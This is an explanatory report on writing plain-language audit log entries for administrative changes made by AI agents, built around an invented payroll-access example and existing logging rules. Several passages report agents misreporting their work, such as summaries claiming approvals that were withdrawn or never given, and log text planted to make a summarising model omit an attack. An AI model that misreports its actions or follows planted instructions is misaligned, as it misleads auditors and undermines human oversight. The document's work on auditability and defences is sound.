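# Plain-language audit logs for administrative actions taken by AI agents

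## Audit logs, administrative actions and what an auditor needs

An audit log is a record of actions that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not there can check them later. Drug manufacturers, banks and government agencies have kept such logs of their computer systems for decades, usually assuming that a person was at the keyboard. That assumption fails for AI agents, which are software driven by a language model that takes actions through tools. Organisations now let agents create accounts, change group memberships and edit access policies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with traceable identity, legibility and human oversight.

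Most audit logs consist of structured records, with named fields that software can search and compare. A plain-language entry states the content of such a record in a sentence or short text for a human reader. When an agent has made a change, the reader wants to know what changed, on whose behalf, why, and who approved it.

### Access control and the Payroll-Admins example

An administrative action is a change to a system's accounts, permissions, policies or settings. Changing who may pay employees through a payroll program is an administrative action, while paying an employee is ordinary use. The first is a matter of access control, which is the accounts, groups, roles and rules that determine who may do what in a system.

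An account is the identity under which a person or a program logs in. A group is a named list of accounts. An administrator can give a permission to the group once and then only has to keep the list up to date. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "payroll editor", that an administrator attaches to an account or a group. A policy is a rule that the system applies to each request, such as allowing members of a certain group to change bank details only from the company's own network. Software vendors use these words loosely, and some products use groups in place of roles.

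A constructed example, with an invented company and invented people, puts the parts together. On 12 October 2026 Dana Ruiz asks an agent called access-helper to give a contractor, Kofi Osei, access to the payroll system for two days. Lena Park, who owns that system on the company's behalf, approves. The agent adds Osei to the group Payroll-Admins, and its harness, the program that runs the agent and calls tools for it, writes this record:

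```
{
  "time": "2026-10-12T09:14:07Z",
  "system": "company-directory",
  "actor": "agent:access-helper",
  "on_behalf_of": "user:druiz",
  "operation": "group.member.add",
  "target": {"user": "kosei", "type": "contractor"},
  "group": "payroll-admins",
  "before": "not_member",
  "after": "member",
  "expires": "2026-10-14T17:00:00Z",
  "reason": "HR-2291",
  "approval": {"by": "lpark",
               "as": "payroll_system_owner",
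               "time": "2026-10-12T09:02:51Z"},
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

In plain language the same entry could read:

> On 12 October 2026 at 09:14 UTC, the agent access-helper added the contractor Kofi Osei to the group Payroll-Admins until 17:00 UTC on 14 October. Dana Ruiz had requested the change for ticket HR-2291, and Lena Park, the owner of the payroll system, had approved it at 09:02.

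This entry deserves more care than the thousands of others that a company's systems write in a day, because wrongly granted access can make later changes look legitimate. If the agent had paid Osei twice by mistake, the company would have lost one payment, and the payroll accounts would show it. If the agent adds him to Payroll-Admins by mistake, he will pass every permission check that the payroll system runs on him for two days. If he changes a colleague's bank details on 13 October, that day's log will show an authorised user making a permitted change. An auditor can find the fault only by going back to the entry that made him an administrator.

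The effect can also spread to other people. If members of Payroll-Admins can add further members, Osei can give others access, and they are not removed when his own membership expires on 14 October. A policy change reaches further, since it alters what everyone under that policy can do next. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the use of administrative privileges and changes to security attributes as examples of events worth logging. It also includes an optional, stricter measure in which analysts examine the full text of privileged commands on a separate system.

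### Debugging logs, monitoring feeds and transcripts

Several other records of the access-helper's work will probably exist, but no single one is likely to be enough for an audit.

Programmers use debugging logs to find faults in software. An entry for 12 October might record that the directory responded after 212 milliseconds on the second try. Programmers decide what to log, change the level of detail when investigating a bug, and delete old files when the disk fills up. These practices make sense for debugging, but they mean that a missing entry is only weak evidence that an action didn't happen.

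A monitoring feed is for the people currently running the system. It might show fourteen group changes in the past hour and raise an alarm at fifty. Counts and samples are enough for this purpose, but an auditor asking about Kofi Osei needs the record of the one change that concerned him. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern tracing and dashboards are not enough, because a dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any protection of the record against alteration.

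The more serious candidate is the agent transcript, the stored sequence of the user's messages, the model's text, the tool calls and their results. It often holds more detail than the audit log, but it mixes what happened with what the model wrote about it. For example, access-helper may end by writing that Osei now has access even though the directory refused the call. The transcript may also lack events outside the conversation, such as Park's approval if she gave it in another program. And it can run to hundreds of pages, with only two lines about the change to access control. An auditor who already has a question about a log entry may find the transcript useful, but reading transcripts is a poor way to find out which actions to question.

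An audit log differs from other logs in that somebody decided in advance which events it should record and for whose benefit. NIST expects an organisation to state why the event types it chose are adequate for investigations after the fact. A 2016 OECD guideline for drug-safety laboratories defines an audit trail (the drug regulators' usual term for an audit log) as documentary evidence of activities that affected the content or meaning of a record. It also requires that a change not hide the original entry and be traceable to the person who made it. In a presentation citing the guideline, the Danish medicines inspector Alstrup (2024) compares electronic documentation without a working audit trail to notes written with a pencil that has a rubber on the other end.

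### Accountability, auditability, auditing

How much an audit log must contain depends on what the auditor needs to conclude from it. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system has it if an auditor can work out afterwards whether the system followed the policy and, if not, who was responsible. Auditability means that the system creates, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A company can therefore have an auditable system that nobody audits, or pay for an audit that reaches no finding because the system doesn't provide enough evidence.

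Nian and colleagues' central thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as something an auditor does with evidence. The everyday meaning is broader. A company could decide that Lena Park answers for whatever happens in the payroll system, regardless of what any log contains, and she would be accountable in the everyday sense. But the company would still have no way of finding out whether anyone broke a rule on 12 October, and the thesis is about this narrower ability.

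They also spell out what a finished finding consists of. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where V is the auditor's verdict and each letter stands for something the auditor must be able to fill in. In the payroll case:

- s is the action under audit, here the addition of Osei to Payroll-Admins.
- c is the context in which it happened. It matters, for example, whether the directory had refused an earlier attempt and the agent tried again in a different way.
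- ν (the Greek letter nu) is the result of checking the action against a stated policy.
- r is the responsible party or chain of parties, which runs from Ruiz through access-helper to the directory, with Park's approval on the way.
- σ (sigma) is the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record.

If any of the five is missing, the finding is incomplete or can't be trusted. This definition has not yet been tested as a procedure, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of this kind on any deployed system.

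The wording of a log entry affects an audit most directly when the auditor checks the entry against policy. Suppose a contractor may join Payroll-Admins only if the owner of the payroll system has approved it beforehand. The record above shows Park's approval at 09:02 and the change at 09:14, so the auditor would find that the company complied. If Park had approved it at 11:30, the auditor would find a violation, even if she would have agreed before the change if asked. If the harness had no field for approvals, the log would look the same whether Park had approved Osei's membership in time or not at all. Nian and colleagues call this outcome undecidable.

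A case is undecidable when the log lacks the fact needed to judge whether someone followed the rule, so an auditor can't settle it by studying the same log for longer. Nian and colleagues judge a rule against a single audit record, but in practice an auditor may find a dated message in Park's mailbox that settles the matter. It therefore makes sense to call a case undecidable only when none of the surviving records can show whether someone followed the rule. An auditor should not count such a case as compliance just because she found no violation, since a log with few fields would then get better results than a log with many.

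These verdicts cover only rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "the owner approved beforehand". Nian and colleagues call these rules structural policies. Software cannot use the payroll record to check that "nobody receives more access than the task requires", because every field may be in order even if Osei needed only to read one report. A verdict of compliance shows that the company followed the particular rule, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether the access was a good idea.

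### Older rules on what a record must contain

The fields in the payroll record long predate AI agents. AU-3, "Content of Audit Records", a safeguard in NIST's catalogue, lists six things a record must establish: what type of event occurred, when, where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. The payroll record covers all six, giving the type as an addition to a group, the place as the company directory, the source as access-helper and the outcome as success, along with the time and the names. Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, issued in August 2025, deals mainly with software updates and patches and did not change the six items (NIST, 2025).

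AU-3 includes neither a reason nor an approval. An organisation may add further items, and NIST suggests the access control rules that the system invoked, but it also cautions against adding too much, since extra information can mislead, make important entries harder to find and expose private information. The privacy risk applies to the payroll sentence, which names three people and a personnel ticket. Two related controls are more relevant to agents. AU-10 calls for irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed a given action, which can include giving approval. AU-7 provides for summaries that are more meaningful to analysts, provided that producing them does not alter the content or time order of the original records, so a plain sentence can accompany the structured record but cannot replace it.

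The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further on approvals and readability in Part 11, its rule for electronic records (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). Companies under the rule must be able to produce accurate and complete copies of their records in both human-readable and electronic form. Their systems must generate time-stamped audit trails, and later changes must not obscure earlier entries.

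The rule's signature requirements are the part most relevant to Lena Park. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, for which the eCFR text gives review, approval, responsibility and authorship as examples. Any human-readable version must include the same information. If the payroll record ended with only "lpark", a reader couldn't tell whether Park had approved the change, looked it over afterwards or merely received a notification.

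The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It asks manufacturers to consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. Audit trails must be "convertible to a generally intelligible form", and someone must review them regularly. Manufacturers should document the reason for any change or deletion of GMP-relevant data, and record the creation, change and cancellation of access authorisations. The requirement to record access changes is the closest any of these older texts comes to describing the payroll example.

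Annex 11 currently has two versions. As of early December 2026, the one in force for human medicines is revision 1, in operation since 30 June 2011. The other is a July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (an association of medicines inspectorates) prepared jointly with EU inspectors. Under the draft, which is much stricter on access, every user should have a unique and personal account, and a shared account violates data integrity unless it is read-only. The Commission has closed its *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which covered the draft. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that regulators had received a significant number of comments. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for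 sending a final text to the Commission, which must then adopt it. Separate rules have applied to veterinary medicines since 16 July 2026, including the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025).

Neither the FDA's rule nor Annex 11 applies to an ordinary company's payroll, but they are useful evidence of what experienced inspectors found they needed. The texts agree only in part. All of them call for the time of the action and a way to identify who acted. Only Annex 11 requires a reason, and only for changes to GMP-relevant data, so on a strict reading a manufacturer would have to record a change like Osei's membership but not explain it. None of the texts has a separate field for the person on whose behalf the actor worked. A generous reader of AU-3 could count Dana Ruiz among the individuals associated with the event, but a company that logged only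 the name access-helper could argue that it had also met the requirement.

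## What plain language means in a log entry

ISO 24495-1, the International Organization for Standardization's 2023 plain language standard, defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design let the intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard* reproduces this definition.

The intended reader of a log entry is the auditor. She has to find the entry for Kofi Osei's addition to Payroll-Admins among thousands of others, understand that Osei became an administrator and didn't just gain access to a payslip, and use the entry to determine whether the payroll system's owner approved the change beforehand. An entry that reads "Kofi is all set up in payroll now!" would help her with almost none of this, even though its words are short and familiar.

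The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists the standard's four principles as relevant, findable, understandable and usable. A relevant entry leaves out details its readers don't need, such as how many milliseconds the directory took to respond. Most users of the standard write for the general public, but according to Document Center's *ISO-24495-1 › Plain language* it also applies to technical writing and to controlled languages, which restrict vocabulary and grammar. Log entries can restrict both heavily. A company could decide, for example, that "added" always means a new membership and "changed" always means that one value replaced another. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO 24495.1:2024* (2024), the Australian edition, includes evaluating a document with its readers, so counting words per sentence isn't enough to show whether an entry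 is plain.

The definition does not mention accuracy. An auditor could easily find, understand and use a sentence that names the wrong approver, and reach the wrong verdict as a result. A log entry must therefore also match the record behind it.

### Why the sentence cannot replace the record

NIST permits summaries of audit records only if the originals survive intact, and there are practical reasons to keep the originals. Software can find every contractor who joined Payroll-Admins in 2026 by comparing two fields, but to find them in sentences it would have to handle every phrasing. Sentences also tend to lose precision. "Until 14 October" could mean the beginning or the end of that day, whereas the field contains 17:00 UTC. Finally, people need the original record to correct a bad sentence or write a new one for a different reader, because they can't reliably rebuild the fields from the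 old sentence.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that audit records need a structure fixed in advance because people will use them as evidence. By that reasoning, the evidence shouldn't be free text, but it can still be displayed in a readable form. The audit log described in Redpanda's *Review the Audit Log* stores records as fields and displays them in a table that shows the agent's name and the person accountable for it. For configuration changes, the reader can also open the versions from before and after the change.

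A plain-language log entry can only report what the underlying record contains. Solace, which sells a platform for running agents, explains in *Managing Audit and Compliance* that its audit log deliberately omits the arguments of tool calls to keep personal data out. An entry for the Payroll-Admins change would contain the user, the agent, the name of the tool, the session and the duration, but not who joined which group. An auditor would have to look elsewhere for these most important facts.

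### Three ways to write the sentence

The simplest method is a fixed template, in which software inserts the fields into a sentence that somebody wrote in advance. Google's administrator console uses templates. For a new group member, Google's *Admin Audit Activity Events* gives the format "User {USER_EMAIL} created under group {GROUP_EMAIL}". With account names in place of email addresses, the payroll entry would be:

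> User kosei created under group payroll-admins

A reader who doesn't know the product could easily think someone had opened a new account for Osei. The sentence also lacks the actor, the reason and the approver. Some other Google templates are better. The one for a changed group setting includes the old and new values, and a template in Google's *Groups Audit Activity Events* for approving a request to join begins with the person who approved it. But the one for bulk uploads gives only the number of members selected and the number of failures. If someone uploaded fifty new payroll administrators from a file, the log entry would include none of their names.

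A template that uses the whole payroll record could produce this:

> 12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC: The agent access-helper added the contractor Kofi Osei (kosei) to the group Payroll-Admins until 14 October 2026, 17:00 UTC. It acted on behalf of Dana Ruiz (druiz). The reason given was HR-2291. Lena Park (lpark), the payroll system owner, approved the change at 09:02 UTC.

This is a little stiff, but an auditor can use it. The main risks are a badly chosen verb, a missing slot and an empty field. If the template always prints "added", refused calls will look like completed changes. If it prints nothing when the approval field is empty, the operation will look like one that needs no approval, so "Approval: none recorded" is safer. Redpanda does this for group memberships. It displays "No groups recorded" and warns in its documentation that the actor may still have belonged to groups.

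Somebody has to write and maintain a template for every operation, but after that each entry takes almost no work. Anyone who knows the operation can find a mistake by reading the template, even before any entry exists. A mistake in the template affects every entry made from it, but correcting the template also corrects the old entries if the system stores the fields and generates the sentences on demand.

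The second method is to give the fields to a language model and ask for a summary. It might write:

> The agent gave Kofi Osei temporary access to payroll so he could help with the October pay run. Lena Park approved the request.

This is more pleasant to read, but the October pay run is a guess, because the record contains only a ticket number. The summary also omits Ruiz, the end time and the fact that Osei became an administrator. A summary of another record might contain different mistakes, so checking a hundred summaries doesn't guarantee that the next one is right.

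Good instructions help a model write clear log entries, but they have to suit an audit. *Hodoscope* (2026), which describes a tool for discovering misbehaviour in agents' activity, includes a prompt for summarising single actions. Its rule that the model must never describe a failed action as if it had succeeded would suit any log. The prompt also tells the model to infer a motive in about ten words and to use generic phrasing, so that similar actions in different projects get nearly identical summaries. That makes patterns easier to spot, but an audit log written this way would omit the names and give a guessed motive instead of the actual reason.

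A model-written summary requires one model call per entry, plus time for someone to check it with the record beside it. Software can confirm that the names and times match the fields, but a clause such as "so that he could help" is harder to check automatically.

With the third method, the acting agent writes the account itself. After finishing its task, access-helper might write:

> I've set Kofi up in payroll for two days. Dana asked for this and Lena is happy with it, so everything is in order.

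This takes very little extra work, because agents usually write a closing message anyway. The agent has also processed the conversation, so it may include useful details that the record lacks, such as why Ruiz asked for two days. But anything in the conversation can end up in the account as a fact. "Lena is happy with it" could be based on Park's approval, or on a remark by Ruiz that Lena wouldn't mind.

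Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured this kind of error in summaries that agents write for their own later use. Many harnesses replace an agent's conversation with such a summary when the conversation becomes too long. Chu had small open-weight models carry out synthetic office and coding tasks, and compared their summaries with a ledger of what they were permitted to do. In a follow-up round on fresh tasks, two AI readers confirmed false claims of permission in 1 of 1,044 summaries from one model and 14 of 1,094 from another. One summary gave a man's approval as valid, with a condition attached, although he had withdrawn it two steps after giving it. Across three rounds, the readers confirmed such claims in 42 summaries, of which 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a comment from someone who had no authority to approve.

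These rates probably understate the mistakes of the models tested, because the AI readers examined only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes. But even at 1%, a company whose agents make 10,000 changes a year would have about a hundred entries with a false approval, worded like the rest. If the agent's account is the only record of a change, nobody can find the error from the log.

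Templates are therefore the best default for administrative actions, which come in a limited number of types and repeat often. A company can still keep the agent's own description of an action, as long as a label names the agent as the writer.

### Testing a sentence against its record

A test of whether a log sentence is faithful to the record needs two parts, because the sentence can omit facts or add unsupported ones. In the first part, a reader sees only the sentence and writes down the operation, the parameters that determine its effect, the actor, the person it acted for, the reason, and the approver. Someone then compares these answers with the record. In the second part, a checker looks for the field in the record that supports each claim in the sentence.

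A sentence is faithful if the reader learns from it every fact in the record about those five items and nothing from outside the record. The outcome counts as part of the operation, because an addition that was refused did not happen. An empty field also counts as a fact, namely that the system recorded nothing there.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a version of the first part on coding agents. They gave a language model only an agent's final report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The model recovered about a fifth of the action log. They scored the answers with F1, which combines missed and invented items into one number. For an audit log, it is better to count them separately, because a correct date doesn't make up for an invented approval. Their six action types, such as "read" and "write", are also too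 coarse for an audit log, because a sentence that named the wrong group would still get full marks.

The entry "updated permissions as requested" is vague. The reader can't tell whether someone gave Osei access or took it away, and the entry omits the group, the duration, the actor and the approver. "As requested" also adds a claim that the change matched the request, but the entry would read the same if Ruiz had asked for two days and the agent had granted two years. A hurried reader may even take the phrase to mean that someone approved the change.

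An overloaded entry has the opposite fault:

> access-helper added Kofi Osei to Payroll-Admins, removed him from Payroll-Readers and extended his account until 14 October after notifying Dana Ruiz and Lena Park, who approved.

The entry includes all the names, but it doesn't make clear whether the date applies to the group membership or only to the account, whether Ruiz also approved, or whether Park approved all three changes. The entry fails because two careful readers could interpret it differently, even if one of them is right. Writing a separate entry for each change, with its own approval, would fix this.

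Even the first plain-language entry for the Payroll-Admins example goes slightly beyond the record. It has Dana Ruiz requesting the change, but the "on_behalf_of" field shows only that the agent acted for her. "On behalf of Dana Ruiz" would be faithful. The full names come from the staff directory, not the record, so if the company later gives the account druiz to a new employee, a sentence generated on demand will name the wrong person. It helps to print the account name as well and to store the person's name when the change happens.

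Automating the second part of the test is difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether actions in the log supported claims in agents' reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims, but the human coder found support for only 36%. Chu had the opposite problem with the rule-based program, which flagged 289 summaries for false claims of permission. The AI readers confirmed only 39 of these, and many of the others correctly stated that an action needed no approval. People also find such judgements hard. On a sample of 60 items, a human reader and the AI readers agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Templates avoid much of this work because a checker can test each template once instead of every sentence.

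A sentence that passes is faithful to its record, but the record itself may be wrong.

### How people read agent traces

The test assumes a reader who pays attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser and showed its steps in a trace, a list of actions with summaries in between.

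In the first study, participants ran several tasks with the agent at the same time. One participant who was ordering food read in the log that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

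The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it wrong in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps and in 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations may be more informative. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical.

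The third study compared the usual trace with a new display that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Two other groups ran similar comparisons for their own displays. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) showed people the web pages an agent had relied on, with the important passages highlighted. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) turned a coding agent's log into a structured diagram.

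| Study | Participants | Correct, usual → new display | Time, usual → new display | Confidence on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | 73% → 77% | 233 → 221 s | 4.17 → 4.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 75% → 82% | 168 → 130 s (correct answers only) | 4.82 → 6.05 |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 76% → 95% | 100 → 44 s | not reported |

People were faster with the new display in all three studies, but only Yan and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy. This may be because they asked multiple-choice questions about the trace itself, such as where an error had occurred. In the other two studies, people had to judge whether the agent's final answer was right, which often depended on facts outside the trace. An auditor has to answer both kinds of question. A better layout should help her see who approved Osei's membership and when, but it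 will probably help her less in judging whether he should have had access.

More worryingly, participants who accepted a wrong answer in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were more confident with the new display (4.8) than with the usual trace (3.6). The display showed a green tick whenever the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, even if it had not been. A log that turned an agent's claim of approval into an "Approved" label would invite the same mistake.

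All three studies were small, and none involved auditors or logs of administrative actions. The participants read long traces, so the results can't show how people would read an entry of one or two sentences. A company could find out by planting errors in copies of its entries and counting how many its auditors catch.

Some research supports short entries with easy access to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 agent runs and found that a person needed only about three of the twelve steps in an average run to verify the answer. Yan and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. An auditor should be able to click on "approved by Lena Park" and see the approval field it is based on.

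### Views for auditors, users and affected people

Other people also have a claim to know about the change. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that one trace rarely serves every audience, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a short trace may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend separate views for different roles, all linked to the same action identifier and source record.

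In the payroll case the auditor should see the whole entry. Dana Ruiz needs to know what the agent did on her behalf and whether she can still change it. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to build audit interfaces for users like her. An employee whose bank details Osei could edit has probably never heard of access-helper. According to Shi and DiFranzo, affected people may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. Such a notice might read:

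> From 12 to 14 October, a contractor was able to change employees' bank details. The owner of the payroll system had approved this. To report a wrong change, contact the payroll office and quote reference 4471.

The notice is clear, but the payroll record doesn't fully support it. The record shows that Osei joined Payroll-Admins, but not what members of that group could do. To write the notice's first sentence, the company would also need a record of the group's permissions on those dates. The payroll record also has no identifier that could serve as the notice's reference number.

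Notices of this kind seem to be rare. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. They found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37 and a clear way for people to contest an action in only one. Because they looked only at public material, they may have missed procedures that companies don't publish.

A view for a particular reader can leave things out, and often should for privacy. But it must not add anything that isn't in the records, so the second part of the faithfulness test applies to every view. The first part applies only to the facts that reader needs.

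### Text supplied by outsiders

Some of the text in a log entry comes from people the company has no reason to trust, such as a contractor who may choose his own display name or a customer who may write a ticket's title. MITRE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* describes the weakness that results when a program builds a log message from external input without making special characters harmless, known as log injection or log forging. In many text logs each line is one entry, so if a name contains a line break, the text after the break can pass for a separate entry. OpenSSF's *CWE 117* explains that attackers can use this to mislead auditors by inserting fake records or hiding real ones.

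Structured formats such as JSON, which the payroll record uses, solve this by escaping the line break, which means writing it as a visible code so that the text stays inside its field. Solace relies on this protection because user identifiers and tool names in its audit log can come from outside. Its software prints a warning if an operator switches to another log writer, since a plain-text or CSV writer could reintroduce the problem.

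A plain-language entry can also reintroduce the risk of forged text, because the display turns the fields back into ordinary text. An attacker may not need special characters. If Osei can register under the name "Kofi Osei, approved by Lena Park", a template will print a grammatical sentence containing a false approval, and escaping won't help. The display should therefore take names from a directory that the company controls, and put any text from outsiders in quotation marks with its source. It should also print the approval from its own field every time. The auditor would then see "Approval: none recorded" in the same entry as the suspicious name.

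Language models may also follow instructions in the text they summarise. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested one older model, gpt-4o-mini, and found that text planted in log fields could make the model's summaries omit or play down an attack. A template cannot follow such instructions, though it can still copy misleading words into an entry.

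## The operation and its parameters

Each log entry template applies to one operation, the named kind of change that a record reports. The operation in the payroll record is `group.member.add`, and its name would be the same if access-helper had added someone to the lunch menu mailing list. An auditor can tell the two changes apart only by their effect-setting parameters, the values that determine what an operation does: whom it affects, how far it reaches, how long it lasts, and what the settings were before and after.

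### Task, operation and API call

People can describe the same change at several levels. Dana Ruiz gave access-helper the task of getting Kofi Osei into the payroll system for two days. To do this, the agent performed an operation on the company directory, adding a member to a group. The harness carried out the operation through API calls, which are requests that one program sends to another. It may have made three calls, to look up Osei's account number, add the account to the group and set the end date.

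The task is too vague to serve as the operation's name. An agent could respond to Ruiz's request by adding Osei to Payroll-Admins, giving him a read-only role or creating a second account for him, and an auditor needs to know which it did. An API call can be too narrow, because it may be only part of a change. Its name can also be uninformative. In Redpanda's audit log, the Action column shows `tools/call` for any tool call that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A reader has to look in another column to find out which tool the agent called.

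A workable rule is to name the smallest change that someone could approve, refuse or undo separately. The end date of Osei's membership is a parameter of the addition, because nobody would approve the date without the membership. Extending the membership on 14 October would be a new operation, because Lena Park might well refuse it.

The name should also show whether access grew or shrank. OpenAI's *Audit Logs*, the reference for the log that a customer's administrators can retrieve, has one event type, `user.updated`, for changing a user's role. Promoting a member to owner and demoting an owner to member have the same name, and only a field inside the entry distinguishes them. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities*, the equivalent catalogue for Claude, has separate types for enabling and disabling a mode in which Claude acts without asking for approval, so anyone skimming the entries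 can see whether the mode was turned on or off. But it also has a catch-all type for updated organisation settings, which, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, covers changes to how long the company keeps its data.

All these vendors use a fixed vocabulary of event types. OpenAI has 59, Anthropic has 645, and Okta, which sells login and identity management, has 1,224. The numbers mostly reflect how much each product does. Fixed names matter more than the number of types because an auditor can find every group addition in October by searching for one name, whichever agent made the change. Templates and alarms also depend on fixed names.

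The directory is a better source for the operation's name than the agent's tools, because the directory carries out the change. The harness already has the tools' names, but the tools' developers chose them, so two tools that make the same change may appear in the log under unrelated names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools are also so general that their names don't identify the operation. An agent that can run any command can create accounts, delete groups and edit policies with a single tool called "shell". If only the harness writes the log, somebody has to maintain a mapping from tools to operations, and for a tool like "shell" the mapping also has to include the arguments.

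A log's vocabulary will change over time, which can split the history of one setting between old and new terms. Redpanda used to record budget changes under "Spending" and later gave budgets their own category, so it tells users to search both categories. A company that renames an operation should keep the old name in a dated list, or an auditor who searches for the new name will conclude that nothing happened before the change.

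### Effect-setting parameters

A value is effect-setting if a different value would have changed who can do what. The target account is effect-setting because choosing a different account would have made someone else a payroll administrator. The directory's response time is not, since everyone's access would be the same if it had taken 300 milliseconds instead of 212.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, argument, scope, context and evidence of provenance. Their "scope" is the authority delegated to the agent. An audit log also needs to record the scope of the change itself. Ruiz might be entitled to have contractors added to any of twelve payroll groups, but access-helper added Osei to only one. If the log contained only the delegated scope, an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had added Osei to one group or all twelve.

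The target is the account, group, role or policy that the operation changes. Many operations have more than one. Adding a member involves a person and a group, and assigning a role involves a person, a role and usually a resource that the role applies to. OpenAI's entry for a new role assignment has fields for the recipient and the resource, but none for the role. An auditor could see that Osei had received some role on a project, but not whether it let him read the project or delete it. The entry includes an identifier for the assignment, which may help while the assignment exists.

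Scope is how far the change reaches, such as one project or the whole organisation. A field that appears to record scope may record something else. For example, OpenAI's log has a field for the project an action belongs to, but actions taken with an administrator's API key all appear under the default project, even if they affected other projects.

A log entry needs a start and an end to show how long a change lasts. A missing end date could mean that the access is permanent or that nobody recorded when it ends, so a permanent membership needs an explicit value. Teleport is a product that controls access to servers and databases. Its log documentation, *Access Controls Audit Events*, includes an example entry for a new lock with an expiry date of 1 January of the year 1, which is the value Go programs store when nobody has set a time. If a template printed that date unchanged, the entry would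 wrongly show that the lock had already expired.

The values before and after an action show whether it changed anything. Anthropic records an `rbac_role_permission_added` entry for each permission that an administrator asks to add to a role, even if the role already had it, so the entry does not prove that the role gained a permission. For a setting in its Smart Reports feature, Anthropic records the old and new values every time someone saves it, so equal values mean that nothing changed. OpenAI's update entries contain the requested values but not the previous ones.

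The earlier values matter most for deletions, because the deleted object no longer exists. Redpanda can show a deleted budget as it was before. OpenAI's entry for a deleted list of permitted network addresses includes the addresses, but its entry for a deleted role contains only the role's identifier. If an agent deleted the wrong role, an administrator would have to search older entries to find out which permissions to restore.

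A log entry needs the outcome as much as the parameters, although the outcome isn't strictly a parameter because the agent doesn't choose it. Teleport's event codes include the outcome. TAL005I means a member was added to an access list, and TAL005E means an attempt to add one failed.

A parameter that looks like a technical detail is easy to omit. Anthropic logs the creation of federation rules, which let programs that have logged in elsewhere use an account on its platform. A rule can include a condition that restricts which programs qualify, but the log entry omits it. In the log, a rule that admits a single build server could therefore look much like one that admits every program a company runs.

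### Coverage and fidelity

A log may have no entry for an action, or an entry with too little information for an auditor. Nian and colleagues measure these failures separately, as coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the fraction of policy-relevant actions about which the log contains anything at all. To measure fidelity, they take the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct each covered action's effect, calculate the fraction of those fields that the log contains, and average the fractions across covered actions.

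Suppose access-helper makes four changes in a morning and the log has entries for three, so coverage is 75%. Suppose reconstructing each change takes seven fields: operation, account, group, value before, value after, end date and outcome. If two entries have all seven and the third has only the operation, fidelity is (7/7 + 7/7 + 1/7) / 3, or about 71%. Deleting the third entry would lower coverage to 50% but raise fidelity to 100%. A company that reports only one of these numbers can hide missing entries or missing fields.

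OpenAI's log does not record every change in who has access. It records when an administrator assigns a role to a group, but none of its 59 event types covers adding a person to a group, and the entry for an updated group contains only the group's new name. If a company gave a powerful role to a group and added Osei to the group a week later, the log would not show when he gained access. The company's own directory might, if the company manages its groups there.

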